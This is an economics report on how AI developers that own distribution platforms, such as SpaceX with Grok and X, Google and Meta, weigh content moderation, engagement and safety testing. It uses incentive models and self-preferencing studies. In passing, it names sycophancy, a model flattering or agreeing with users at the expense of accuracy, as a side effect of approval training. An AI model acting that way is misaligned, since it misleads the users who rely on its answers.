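# How owning the distribution platform changes an AI developer's incentives

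## What it means for an AI developer to own distribution

A company that trains an AI model can get the model's answers to people in two basic ways. It can sell access, as Anthropic does when a bank builds Anthropic's Claude into its customer service page and pays for the text Claude processes. The bank designs the page, picks the topics the assistant may discuss and handles complaints. Or the company can put the model into its own service. Grok, developed by Elon Musk's company xAI, writes public replies on the social network X, formerly Twitter, and SpaceX now owns both xAI and X.

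If the bank's assistant gives an offensive answer, the bank suffers first, and Anthropic suffers if the bank complains or takes its business elsewhere. If Grok posts an offensive reply on X, the company that trained the model also displays the reply, sells the advertising around it and pays the people who decide whether to take it down. It also benefits from any attention the reply attracts. This report is about how that difference changes what a developer gains or loses from moderating content, keeping people engaged and testing a model before release.

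A model developer here is a company that trains a general-purpose AI model, one that can write, answer questions or make images across many subjects. Economists often call such a model a foundation model. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, a working paper on competition in the AI market, Korinek and Vipra (2024) use that term for large models that learn from vast amounts of data and that people can then adapt to specific tasks. A platform is a service through which content or answers reach users, such as a social network, a search engine, a messaging service or a chat app. Owned distribution means that the developer of a model also controls the platform that carries its outputs. Under separate ownership, the model and the platform belong to different firms.

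One company can have both arrangements at once, so the terms apply to a single channel at a time. SpaceX also sells Grok to outside software makers through an application programming interface (API), which lets one company's program send requests to another's. A shop that runs its assistant through the API is an example of separate ownership, even though the same model also posts on X.

Corrigan (2025), in *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, lists product distribution as one of four chokepoints in the AI supply chain, alongside computing resources, data and access to models. Corrigan argues that large technology companies can use control of distribution to decide which AI products succeed and which fail. This concern is about rivals being kept from the public. How an owner runs its own model on its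 own platform is a separate question, which arises even when rivals have full access.

### Degrees of ownership

Developers differ in how much they decide about the setting in which people meet their models.

A developer that only sells access to its model decides very little about the product. The buyer writes the assistant's standing instructions, chooses who may log in and keeps the relationship with the user. The developer processes the requests and bills for them, though it can refuse some requests and cut off a customer that breaks its terms. The buyer can also switch to a competitor. When Korinek and Vipra surveyed the market in September 2024, they counted 14 companies with models better than the original GPT-4, which OpenAI had released 18 months earlier, and they judged the leading models to be close substitutes.

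A developer gives up even more control when it gives its model away for anyone to download, because it no longer sees the requests users make. Meta, the owner of Facebook, released its Llama models this way, but its licence covered only companies with fewer than 700 million monthly users. Korinek and Vipra interpret this condition as a way to keep competing social networks from benefiting.

A developer that runs its own chat app, such as ChatGPT or Claude, designs the interface, sets the usage limits, stores the chat history and decides whether to show advertisements. An answer normally reaches only the person who asked for it, unless that person copies it elsewhere.

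On a feed, people see outputs they didn't request. Someone scrolling through X comes across Grok's replies to strangers, and the owner's ranking system determines how many people see each one. In 2025, OpenAI opened a feed of AI-generated video called Sora, and Meta opened one called Vibes. A feed's audience can be much larger than the model's user base. SpaceX estimates in its *S-1/A*, the prospectus for its June 2026 share sale, that X and Grok together had about 550 million monthly active users in March 2026, of whom about 117 million used Grok's AI features. Roughly four in five therefore did not use Grok that month, though many may have read what it wrote.

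Search and messaging services with billions of users give a developer the widest reach. Google places AI answers above the links in its search engine, and Meta places its assistant inside WhatsApp. People come to these services for other reasons. Someone who opens WhatsApp to message a relative finds the assistant already there, and Meta decides how prominent the assistant's button is and whether the user can remove it.

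### Who owns what at the end of 2026

X has changed owners twice since the start of 2025. Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and founded xAI as a separate company in March 2023. In 2024 Korinek and Vipra described xAI as a firm that benefited from a close relationship with X. xAI then took over X in March 2025, and SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, bought the combined business in February 2026. SpaceX listed its shares on Nasdaq in June. It reports Grok, X and its AI computing as one segment of its accounts, and in its prospectus it calls X a "foundational distribution and data engine" for its AI business. The structure may change again. In SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026), the quarterly report to the end of September, management refers to evaluating a combination with Tesla, Musk's car company.

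| Company | Models | Platforms it owns | Main source of revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SpaceX (xAI and X) | Grok | X, Grok app | AI segment, including leased computing capacity: 52% (third quarter of 2026) |
| Google (Alphabet) | Gemini | Search, YouTube, Gmail, Android, Gemini app | Advertising (2025) |
| Meta | Llama and the other models behind Meta AI | Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, Meta AI app | Advertising (2025) |
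| OpenAI | GPT | ChatGPT | Business customers: just over half (third quarter of 2026) |
| Anthropic | Claude | Claude app | Business customers (2025) |
| Microsoft | MAI; also uses OpenAI's models | Bing, LinkedIn, Windows, Microsoft 365, Copilot | Cloud services and software (2025) |
| ByteDance | Doubao | Douyin, Doubao app, TikTok (in the US, a minority stake) | Advertising, by outside estimates (2025) |

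The revenue entries for SpaceX and OpenAI cover the third quarter of 2026, while the others cover 2025 and may have changed since. ByteDance is a private company and does not publish full accounts.

The AI segment, which the company has renamed "Super Intelligence", took in $7.56 billion of SpaceX's $14.6 billion in third-quarter revenue, according to Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*. That 52% share is a poor guide to X's revenue because it includes computing capacity that SpaceX leases to Anthropic and Google. The first-quarter figures give a better idea of what X and Grok earn. SpaceX then described the segment's revenue as advertising on X, subscriptions to X and Grok, data licensing and API access, which totaled $818 million, about 17% of the company's revenue. Advertising had fallen by $100 million from a year earlier, which SpaceX attributes to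 a rebuild of its advertising system, while subscriptions had risen by $177 million.

OpenAI's revenue rose nearly 50% to $10 billion in the third quarter, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (Blake, 2026) reports that business customers supplied more than half of it. Business revenue can also come through distribution that OpenAI owns, since a firm that buys ChatGPT accounts for its staff is using OpenAI's own app. Advertising is a newer and smaller source of revenue. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that the company's finance chief put ad revenue at an annualized $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, the online shopping day at the end of November. An annualized rate projects a short period's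 revenue over twelve months, so one measured around a shopping holiday tends to overstate the yearly total. Even so, $3 billion is less than a tenth of the yearly revenue that the third quarter implies.

Of the seven companies, Anthropic comes closest to selling only access to its models, though it also has a chat app. It is no longer small, with revenue of $16.3 billion in the first six months of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*).

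Some of these companies are legally separate but closely tied. Anthropic owns no feed, but it rents computers from the owner of X. Microsoft holds a stake in OpenAI and builds OpenAI's models into its own products. Korinek and Vipra report that at the end of 2023, OpenAI's own offerings accounted for 39% of spending on generative AI and Microsoft's accounted for 30%, with both using OpenAI's GPT-4 models. More than two-fifths of that combined spending therefore went through Microsoft, which OpenAI did not own.

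### Three decisions, at the model or at the platform

A company that owns both an AI model and the platform around it can address content moderation, engagement and safety testing by changing either one. When separate firms own them, each can make only some of these changes.

Content moderation means deciding what may be generated, posted or recommended, and enforcing those decisions. Around the turn of 2026, for example, users of X made large numbers of requests for Grok to produce sexualised pictures of real people. A developer can prevent such pictures by training the model to decline or by running a second program that checks each request and image. Once a picture is on the platform, moderators can delete it, limit how many people see it or suspend the account that asked for it. A social network that carries another firm's model cannot retrain it, and a developer that sells access to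 its model cannot delete posts from someone else's network. A company that owns both can use whichever remedy is cheaper or faster, but it can also leave a gap at one level on the assumption that the other will catch the problem.

SpaceX's AI segment also pays for both training Grok and content moderation services, and it books the advertising revenue from X. If managers cut moderation and advertisers leave as a result, the same segment records both the savings and the lost revenue.

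Engagement is measured use, such as time spent, messages sent or daily active users. A developer can raise it through the model by making answers warmer, having the model remember earlier conversations or ending each reply with a question that invites another message. Training a model on users' approval can also raise engagement, but a known side effect is sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. A developer that owns the platform can also use notifications, the ranking of the feed, the position of the assistant's button and the number of free messages per day to raise engagement.

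The value of an extra hour of use depends on how the developer earns revenue. On X, SpaceX records advertising revenue when a person engages with an ad, so more time on the feed creates more chances to earn. A flat monthly subscription brings in the same amount regardless of use, and every message adds computing costs, so heavy use is profitable only if it leads people to renew or upgrade. A developer that charges other firms by volume earns more from longer conversations, but the firm that owns the app decides whether to send the notification that starts one.

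Safety testing means checking a model or feature for harmful behaviour before and after release. Companies test the model with prepared prompts and hired testers to see whether it explains how to make a weapon, how it answers someone who writes about suicide, and whether a persistent user can talk it out of a refusal. Platform tests cover whether a thirteen-year-old can open the feature, what happens when somebody calls up the assistant under a stranger's photograph, and how far a bad answer spreads before anyone notices. A model that does well on the prepared prompts can still cause trouble in a public feed, because the prompts do not test what happens when other people see its answers.

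When the developer and the platform are separate firms, the developer knows how it trained the model and the platform knows its users, so neither has all the knowledge that good testing needs. A careful platform may ask for test results before it signs, or run its own tests, and it can refuse the deal if it isn't satisfied. A company that owns both has all this knowledge and can test the finished feature as a whole. But it has no outside buyer to satisfy on that channel, and the same executives set the launch date and decide what counts as ready.

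### Hosting and publishing

A platform hosts content when it stores and shows what its users have written, filmed or drawn. It publishes its own output when it shows material its own model generated, making the company the source of the content as well as its distributor.

Liability law depends partly on this distinction, but companies do not always make it in their own figures. SpaceX's measure of "daily posts" counts both what users share on X and what Grok provides to them, and it may include posts from AI-managed accounts. Some material is also hard to classify as one or the other, such as a picture that Grok draws at a user's request and that appears on X under the user's name.

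## What the economics of vertical integration predicts

An AI developer that owns its distribution platform is vertically integrated, meaning that one company owns successive stages of production. Economists have long disagreed about whether vertical integration makes products cheaper or shuts out competitors. Work on how it affects safety and content moderation is much newer and mostly mathematical. This work can show which incentives follow from which assumptions, but we have to study real cases to learn how large those incentives are.

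### One mark-up instead of two

A firm with market power charges more than its costs. When a product passes through two such firms before reaching the buyer, each adds its own mark-up, which economists call double marginalisation. Suppose a platform buys AI answers from a developer and can sell Q of them to the public at a price of P = 10 − Q. Each answer costs the developer 2 to produce, and the platform's only cost is what it pays the developer.

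If the developer and the platform are separate, the developer sets a wholesale price, w. The platform earns (10 − Q − w)Q, which is highest when Q = (10 − w)/2. The developer can work this out in advance, so it expects to earn (w − 2)(10 − w)/2, which peaks at w = 6. The platform then buys 2 units and sells them for 8 each. The developer makes 8 and the platform makes 4, for a joint profit of 12.

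A single owner pays no wholesale price. It earns (10 − Q − 2)Q, which is highest at Q = 4. The price falls to 6 and profit rises to 16. Buyers also gain, because they get twice as much at a lower price. Vipra and Korinek (2024), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, list this as one way integration can benefit consumers, along with closer control over quality.

Use doubles in this example, so if one answer in a hundred contains dangerous advice and the owner changes nothing else, people receive twice as many dangerous answers. The total surplus, meaning the firms' profits plus the value buyers get beyond the price they pay, is 14 with separate firms and 24 with a single owner. The extra 10 comes with two extra units, so society gains from integration as long as the average unit does less than 5 of harm to people outside the transaction.

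Firms can also remove the second mark-up without merging. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, compares a fee for each token, the small chunk of text by which developers bill, with a lump sum added to a fee that covers only the developer's running costs. Unlike the per-token fee, the lump sum does not discourage use. In the example above, the developer could charge 2 per unit plus a fixed payment. The platform would sell 4 units, and any payment between 8 and 12 would leave both firms at least as well off as before. Competition among developers has a similar effect. In early 2024, Vipra and Korinek judged that OpenAI and Google were charging prices that barely covered their variable costs, which would leave little upstream mark-up for a merger to remove.

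Many AI products are free to the user, so the argument applies to them only loosely. A social network that pays another firm's list price for each answer has reason to ration answers. A social network that owns the model pays only the running costs, so it can afford to offer the assistant to more people.

### Sharing the reward for safety

A similar problem arises when two firms both have to work on safety. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study a game between a developer of a general-purpose model and a firm that adapts the model for a particular use. Here the second firm is the platform. The developer first brings the product to a safety level of β0, and the platform then raises it to β1. Each unit of final safety brings in revenue of r, because customers prefer a safer product. The firms agree beforehand that the developer will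 receive a share δ of that revenue. Their payoffs are:

U_G = δrβ1 − c0β0²

U_D = (1 − δ)rβ1 − c1(β1 − β0)²

G stands for the developer (the "generalist") and D for the platform (the "domain specialist"). c0 and c1 measure how expensive safety work is for G and D, respectively. Because the cost grows with the square of the amount of work, each additional unit costs more than the last.

If r = 10, c0 = c1 = 1 and the split is even (δ = 0.5), each party gains 5 from another unit of safety. The platform moves last. Another unit costs it 2(β1 − β0), so it adds 2.5 whatever level of safety the developer provides. The developer knows this, so it expects each unit of its own work to raise final safety by one unit. Another unit costs the developer 2β0, so it also stops at 2.5, and final safety is 5.

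Both firms do too little safety work because another unit is worth 10 to them together, but the firm that does the work collects only 5. Changing the revenue split does not help when their costs are equal. If the developer takes 90% of the revenue, it does 4.5 units of work and the platform does 0.5, so the total is still 5 units.

Laufer and colleagues do not solve the game for a single owner, but it extends easily to that case. An owner that keeps the full 10 from each unit of safety adds units at each stage until the next one would cost 10. It adds 5 units at the model stage and 5 at the platform stage, for a total of 10. Safety doubles, and joint profit rises from 37.5 to 50.

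This is the best theoretical safety argument for owning distribution. The owner internalises the benefit of its safety work, meaning it receives a benefit that would otherwise go to someone else. But the argument only covers safety that customers notice and pay for. Harm to people who never use the product affects neither firm's payoff, so merging the firms adds no incentive to prevent it.

The argument also assumes that the two firms cannot write a contract specifying how much work each will do. Laufer and colleagues compare the firms' position to a prisoner's dilemma. Both would earn more if both did more, but once the developer has done its part, the platform earns more by going back on the deal. If an outsider could measure safety and a court could enforce it, common ownership would lose much of its advantage.

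Tsoy adds competition and gets a partly different answer. In this analysis, one developer serves several rival firms, such as travel agencies that each run a customer service chatbot. The agencies bear the cost of a chatbot's bad advice, while the developer earns access fees. The developer may still invest too little in safety, because the fees don't cover the full value of its work. But the agencies generally invest more than would maximise their industry's profit, because an agency with fewer costly accidents can take sales from its rivals, which benefits that agency more than the industry as a whole. In both papers a separate developer may invest too little, but the results differ for the firms that buy from it.

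### When safety costs engagement

Neither analysis allows for the possibility that safety makes the product less attractive. Tsoy rules this out explicitly, arguing that more safety data only brings the firm closer to the balance of safety and usefulness it already wanted. But safety could conflict with the interests of a platform that depends on engagement, because declining a request, checking ages or suggesting that someone end a long conversation at 2 a.m. can all reduce use.

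The following extension of the game is this report's own. Each unit of final safety still earns s = 10 from users, which separate firms split equally, but it now also costs the platform e in lost engagement. A separate developer does not bear that loss. Safety work costs the same as before, and the platform can add to the developer's safety work but cannot undo it.

A single owner gains s − e from each unit of safety. It does (s − e)/2 units of work at each stage, so it supplies s − e units in total. With separate firms, the developer still supplies 2.5 units. The platform gains 5 − e from each unit it adds, so it adds (5 − e)/2 units if e is below 5 and none otherwise. The two firms together supply 5 − e/2 units in the first case and 2.5 in the second.

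| Engagement lost per unit of safety (e) | Safety with one owner | Safety with separate firms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 4 | 6 | 3 |
| 6 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 7.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 2.5 |

The single owner is safer until e reaches 7.5 and less safe after that. It bears every consequence of its choice, which made it safer in the original game but now leads it to cut safety work that a separate developer would have continued.

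Changing some of the assumptions only moves the switching point. The switch comes at e = 6 if the developer receives 80% of what users pay for safety, and at e = 9 if it receives 20%. Without some of the other assumptions, there would be no switch at all.

The most important assumption is that the developer's income does not depend on engagement. Suppose instead that the developer bears half of e, perhaps because it charges by volume and loses fees when conversations get shorter. Separate firms then supply (10 − e)/2, half of what a single owner supplies at every value of e below 10. Developers commonly charge by volume when they sell access, so real separation may protect safety less than the table suggests.

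The result also depends on the platform being unable to undo the developer's work. If removing safety cost the platform as much as adding it, separate firms would again supply only (10 − e)/2. A platform that downloads a model and retrains it is close to that position, and so is one that can easily switch to a less careful supplier.

Finally, the platform has to agree to carry the model. When e is above 5, the model's built-in safety costs the platform more than it brings in. At e = 8 the shortfall is 7.5, so the platform will carry the model only if it earns at least that much from the model in other ways.

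Separation therefore does better only under fairly narrow conditions. The loss from lower engagement has to offset three-quarters of what users will pay for safety, and the developer has to be insulated from that loss and hard to replace. These conditions are more likely to hold for some features than for others. Blocking instructions for a bomb would probably barely reduce engagement on a social network, whereas making a companion chatbot less flattering could reduce it a lot.

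### Why a weak safety standard can backfire

Laufer and colleagues designed their game to study regulation. A regulator sets a minimum safety level, or floor, for the developer, the platform or both. In the game, a low floor on the finished product can reduce safety, even though the firms could carry on as before.

With the same numbers as before and no engagement cost, unregulated safety is 5 and each firm earns 18.75. Suppose the regulator requires the platform to reach a safety level of 4. If the developer does no safety work, the platform must reach 4 by itself or leave the market. The platform's half of the revenue is 20 and its costs are 16, so it stays and earns a profit of 4. The developer keeps the other 20 and spends nothing. That is more than the 18.75 it earned before, so it stops working on safety, and final safety falls from 5 to 4.

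In this example, any floor between 3.75 and 5 has the same effect. A floor of 3 changes nothing, because the developer would lose too much revenue by relying on it. A floor of 6 raises safety to 6, but the developer does only about half a unit of the work and the platform's profit falls to zero.

A floor on both firms works much better. If the developer must reach 5 and the finished product must reach 10, safety rises to 10 and each firm earns 25. A single owner would choose the same levels without a rule. Each firm was willing to do more if the other did too, and the rule guarantees that both will. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be why some companies ask for regulation.

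They prove that if costs are quadratic and safety is the only attribute, some floor will backfire however the firms divide revenue, as long as both get a share. They also simulated 49,686 games in which the firms chose performance as well as safety, and found the effect there too when the floor on the platform was just below the unregulated level.

Tsoy finds that safety floors do not backfire. They raise safety whether they apply to the developer or to the firms downstream, although strict ones cut profits and might drive the developer out of the market. Tsoy attributes the difference from Laufer and colleagues' result to their game's simple cost function and its lack of an explicit account of competition and bargaining. Timing probably matters too. In their game, the firms fix their shares before anyone works on safety, so a developer that does less of that work keeps the same percentage.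 In Tsoy's game, they bargain over the fee after the developer has invested, and a worse model earns a lower fee. Backfiring seems to be a real possibility under some contracts, and regulators deciding whom to regulate have reason to know about it, but I would not treat it as a general law.

It cannot happen in this form to a company that owns both stages, because there is no second firm to leave the work to. If the owner already supplies 10 units of safety, a floor of 4 has no effect. If lost engagement has reduced the safety the owner supplies to 2, as at e = 8 in the table, a floor of 3 raises it to 3.

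### Advertising, subscriptions and content moderation

The size of e depends partly on how the platform makes money. Liu, Yildirim and Zhang (2021), in *Social Media, Content Moderation, and Technology*, work out how advertising and subscriptions affect what a social network deletes.

In the model, users vary in extremeness, x, from 0 to 1. Users enjoy posting, and more extreme users enjoy it more, by an amount αx. Everyone also gets a value v from reading, minus a penalty for each post more extreme than their own views. The platform picks a cutoff, y, and deletes every post above it. Users leave if the platform deletes their posts or if the site annoys them more than they enjoy it.

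An advertising platform earns a fixed amount per user, so it wants as many users as possible. With v = 0.25 and α = 0.2, values from one of the paper's plots, everyone below about 0.53 on the scale stays away if there is no moderation, leaving the platform with 47% of its potential audience. If the platform deletes everything above 0.71, it loses the most extreme users, but everyone else joins and its audience grows to 71%. Moderation is therefore profitable here even if nobody at the company cares about the content.

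A subscription platform sets its cutoff lower, at 0.41. It loses more users, but the mildest readers will pay more for a quieter site. In Liu and colleagues' model, a social planner who wanted to maximise the total wellbeing of all users would delete posts above 0.61. The general formulas for the cutoffs are √(2v) for advertising, √(2v/3) for subscriptions and ½(α + √(α² + 4v)) for the planner. When all three moderate, advertising is always too lax by the planner's standard and subscriptions are always too strict. The planner is also the least likely of the three to moderate at all, because it counts the enjoyment extreme users get from posting.

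A platform's source of revenue also affects whether it wants good moderation tools. A subscription platform always prefers more accurate detection. An advertising platform may turn it down even if it is free, as long as users don't much mind deletions, because imperfect tools let some extreme users stay in the audience that the platform sells to advertisers. This should make us a little suspicious when an advertising company blames its technology for poor moderation, though it doesn't show that any particular company is holding back.

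The paper checks its predictions against the written policies of 103 social media sites. As predicted, sites funded by advertising tended to have less restrictive rules. Only two sites did not moderate, and both relied mainly on subscriptions. The paper calls this evidence preliminary, and written rules may differ from what moderators do.

The planner in this analysis counts only the platform's users, so it leaves out harm to anyone else, such as a woman without an account whose photograph someone turns into a sexualised image. The analysis also assumes that everyone sees every post, with no ranking system, and that advertisers don't care what their ads appear beside. Advertisers who do care would push an advertising platform towards stricter rules.

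The analysis does not consider ownership of an AI model, which would change at least one of the downsides of deleting posts. When a platform deletes a user's post, it risks losing the user. When it deletes a post that its own model wrote, there is no author to lose, although the person who requested the post might leave. The owner can therefore clean up its feed with less risk of losing users than when it deletes human posts. But a developer that used to sell businesses access to its model gains a reason to care about audience size when it acquires an advertising platform.

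*Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) studies how advertising affects the quality of AI assistants' answers. In this analysis, ads make answers less useful. A sponsored product comparison may suit the user less well, and people may hold back personal details that the assistant needs. But better answers make the ads more valuable, so advertising also gives the platform a reason to improve its service.

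Advertising can fund useful service for people who would get none if the platform relied on subscriptions alone, but it worsens service for people on middle plans, which carry some ads. Because those plans are the main alternative to the ad-free one, making them worse lets the platform charge ad-free subscribers more for the same product. Ji and colleagues find that a moderate limit on advertising can be better for users than either a ban or no limit. They model the platform as a monopoly, and it would presumably be less able to raise prices or worsen service if users could switch to a competitor.

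### The cost of being tied to one model

A platform that owns an AI developer, unlike one that buys its AI from outside, may feel obliged to use the in-house model even when a better one becomes available. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, weigh this loss against the gain from removing a mark-up.

The economic model has two periods. In the first, a single developer supplies a deployer, a firm that adapts the developer's AI model and offers it to users. In the second, a rival developer arrives. The deployer learns to adapt the first developer's AI model more cheaply by using it, and in the basic version this experience is useless with any other. The first developer also chooses how much technical information to publish. Publishing more makes its own AI model easier to adapt but also helps the rival.

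If the first developer and the deployer merge, the licence fee between them disappears. The merged firm puts more work into adapting the model, and people use the product more. But Xu and colleagues assume that the merged firm uses only its own model in both periods.

Whether the merger is good for society depends on how much the deployer learns from experience. If it learns a lot, it would have stayed with the first developer anyway, so the merger removes a fee without any loss. If it learns little, it would have switched developers, and the merger can reduce both the firms' joint profit and total welfare, which here includes the excluded rival's profits.

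With the parameter values used in the paper's plots and no learning, the merger doubles use in the first period, from about 3.1 to 6.25. In the second period, use stays at 6.25 under the merger but would reach about 14.1 with separate firms, because the deployer would switch to a rival model that had become much cheaper to adapt. Consumers do better under the merger once the learning parameter passes roughly 0.17, and in this example it can go up to about 0.27.

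The harm shrinks if the merged firm can use the rival's model for some of its work. Microsoft, which puts both its own and OpenAI's models into its products, is closer to this arrangement than a platform that offers only its in-house assistant. As in the mark-up example, the welfare measure counts every increase in use as a benefit and leaves out harm to outsiders, so it cannot be used to judge whether more use of a badly moderated product is good.

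### Shutting out rivals

A platform owner may also avoid rival models to keep them away from customers. Foreclosure means using control of one stage of production to deny rivals customers or inputs at another. A company with both a model and a platform can foreclose rivals by withholding its model from competing apps or by keeping competing models off its platform. Self-preferencing is a milder practice, in which a platform carries rivals' products but gives its own better placement than equally good alternatives. Researchers have measured self-preferencing on several older platforms.

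*The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) analyses a developer that sells access to its model while running an app of its own. The developer can put competing apps at a disadvantage without charging them more, by giving them slower responses, tighter usage limits or fewer features, all of which are hard to detect from outside. A developer whose assistant directs users to other services can also steer them towards its own.

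The developer gains when users leave a competing app for its own, and loses access fees when competing apps shrink or change suppliers. Suppose it earns 10 on each user of its own app and 3 in fees on each user of a competitor's. If poor service drives 100 users away from the competitor, the developer loses 300 in fees. It gains overall if more than 30 of those users move to its own app.

Besanson derives a more general version of this comparison. The incentive to discriminate grows with the profit margin on the developer's own app and with how much an app's quality depends on the model. It falls as access fees rise and as competitors become more willing to leave. The analysis assumes a single model supplier, and Besanson accepts that the incentive is weaker where apps can switch easily. Besanson rates the incentive as strongest for Google and OpenAI in the market of April 2026. For Anthropic,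 it is low in consumer products and higher in coding tools, where Anthropic competes with companies that build on its model. Some inputs are matters of judgement, so this is a ranking of risks and does not show that any of these companies has degraded its service.

Favouritism does not require ownership. Vipra and Korinek note that OpenAI gave a few companies, including Duolingo and Morgan Stanley, early access to GPT-4, which put them ahead of their competitors.

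The classic objection to theories of foreclosure comes from the lawyers and economists of the Chicago school, including Robert Bork and Richard Posner. They argued that a monopolist usually gains nothing by excluding firms from a neighbouring market, because there is only one monopoly profit to earn and the monopolist already earns it.

Using the earlier numbers, suppose the platform is a monopoly and many developers offer equally good models at their cost of 2. The platform buys at 2, sells 4 units at a price of 6 and earns 16. If it bans outside models and uses its own, which also costs 2, it still earns 16. But if an outside model becomes available at 1, the platform could use it to sell 4.5 units at 5.50 and earn 20.25, so the ban would cost it 4.25. A monopolist should therefore welcome good products from other firms, and if it favours its own, it probably does so because its own is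 better or cheaper.

This argument is strong if its assumptions hold, but several of them are doubtful for AI. It assumes the platform can collect the monopoly profit directly, by charging users or the outside firms. Search engines, social networks and messaging services are mostly free to users. If the platform also can't charge an outside assistant for access, the assistant's developer keeps the subscription and advertising revenue. Excluding the assistant then lets the platform capture revenue it could not otherwise get.

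The Chicago argument also assumes that the platform's monopoly is secure. But an assistant that begins as a feature of a search engine might become the place where people start their searches, and so compete with the search engine. A platform owner that expects this may accept lower profits today to keep a future competitor small.

Exclusion can have lasting effects when competitors need many users. A developer kept off a major platform loses revenue and feedback that could improve its model. This may make it a weaker competitor everywhere, including in markets the platform doesn't control. If the loss is large enough to make the developer leave those markets, the platform owner can raise prices there too.

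The owner also may not be a monopolist. Besanson cites 1990 work by Ordover and colleagues, which showed that foreclosure can be profitable even if competitors could manage without the input. The alternatives only need to be worse or more expensive, since higher costs make competitors less of a threat.

Foreclosure would affect safety as well as prices. Users' willingness to pay for safety, s in the extension above, matters to a company only if dissatisfied users can go elsewhere. Suppose e is 6 and excluding rivals reduces s from 10 to 8. The level of safety a single owner provides then falls from 4 to 2.

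Less competition could, however, make AI development safer. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a working paper by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn about a race to build artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. In their analysis, each additional competitor leads every firm to spend a larger share of its resources on speed and a smaller share on safety. They are concerned with catastrophic accidents caused by the rush to be first, whereas s measures what users will pay to avoid problems they can see. A company that keeps rival assistants off its platform could therefore have less reason both to rush its next model and to look after the people using its current one.

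## What happened when earlier platforms carried their own products

Platforms promoted their own products long before they had chatbots. Amazon sells its own brand of batteries next to Duracell's, and Google put its own price comparison service at the top of its search results. In some of these cases, economists and regulators have measured how much better the platforms placed their own products. Other researchers have measured how much less people use a social network when it stops showing them unpleasant posts.

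### Better placement for the owner's products

In *Self-Preferencing at Amazon*, Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2023) examined whether Amazon ranks its own brands above comparable products. They asked frequent Amazon customers in the US to install a browser extension that recorded their search results. The data covered 228,281 results from 3,019 searches by 184 people.

In searches that returned at least one Amazon brand, Amazon's products appeared at position 33 on average and other products at position 43. Part of that gap exists because Amazon's brands are cheaper and have more reviews. But Amazon's brands still ranked about 4 places higher than other products with similar prices, ratings, delivery speed and relevance to the search. Products with paid sponsored listings ranked about 6.5 places higher. Across several versions of the analysis, the advantage of being an Amazon brand was 30%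 to 60% as large as that of being sponsored.

The main weakness of this study is that the economists couldn't see how often people clicked on or bought each product. If shoppers like Amazon's batteries more than their price and ratings suggest, even a neutral algorithm would rank them higher. Waldfogel (2024) raises the same problem for any test that compares the ranks of products with similar listings. In *Measuring Self-Preferencing on Digital Platforms*, Jürgensmeier and Skiera (2023) compared Amazon Basics with other sellers' private-label products and found almost no favouritism after allowing for attributes that can legitimately affect a ranking.

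Amazon's search results changed as regulators increased their scrutiny. May (2025), in *Amazon dialed down self-preferencing amid EU, US scrutiny, economist says*, reports on a study of millions of search listings, which found that Amazon's own products began disappearing from the results in 2023. The US Federal Trade Commission sued the company that September, alleging that it favoured its own products over ones it knew to be better. The timing suggests that Amazon had been choosing to promote its brands, although a company worried about a lawsuit might also abandon a fair ranking.

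Shoppers don't necessarily lose even if Amazon favours its own brands. *Vertical Integration and Consumer Choice* (Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay, 2025) reports a later experiment that hid Amazon's brands from one group of shoppers, hid random products from another and left a third group's results alone. People who couldn't see Amazon's brands chose similar products at similar prices, and they didn't search for longer or spend more time on other shopping sites.

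The economists then used these choices to estimate consumer surplus, the value shoppers get beyond the price they pay. They found that removing Amazon's brands would reduce it by 5.5% in the product categories they studied. Moving the brands down to the positions their characteristics justified would also leave shoppers slightly worse off, because some people prefer these products and benefit from finding them quickly. These short-run estimates don't account for sellers who give up on a new product because Amazon's version will appear above it. One of the economists, Fradkin, took a job at Amazon after completing the research.

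Hotel bookings allow a cleaner comparison because several websites can sell the same room. Kayak compares prices from many booking sites, and its parent company, Booking Holdings, also owns Booking.com. Cure, Hunold and colleagues (2022), in *Vertical integration of platforms and product prominence*, collected Kayak's search results using French internet addresses. They found indications that Kayak displayed offers from its sister companies more prominently than other booking sites' offers for the same hotel at the same price. Hotels also seemed to be less prominent when Expedia, a rival of Booking.com, had the lowest price.

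Kayak said on its website in 2018 that it ordered the offers for each hotel by balancing price against its own revenue. That policy could favour an unrelated booking site that paid Kayak well just as easily as a sister company.

Booking sites also penalise hotels for reasons unrelated to ownership. Hunold, Kesler and Laitenberger studied more than 18,000 hotels in 250 cities between July 2016 and January 2017. They found that Booking.com and Expedia ranked a hotel lower if it charged less on its own website or on a competing one, according to *Hotels Get Worse Rankings When Listed Cheaper on Other Websites*, a summary by the German economic research institute ZEW. A booking site earns its commission only if the customer books there, so it has a reason to rank such a hotel lower even if it has no stake in any competing hotel. Separating a platform from the products it carries would not remove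 this kind of bias.

In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for favouring its own price comparison service, Google Shopping, in 13 European countries. The Court of Justice upheld the fine in 2024. Google showed its own results in boxes at the top of the page, with pictures and text, while competing services appeared as plain blue links that Google's algorithms could push further down (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The Court of Justice upholds the fine of €2.4 billion*, 2024).

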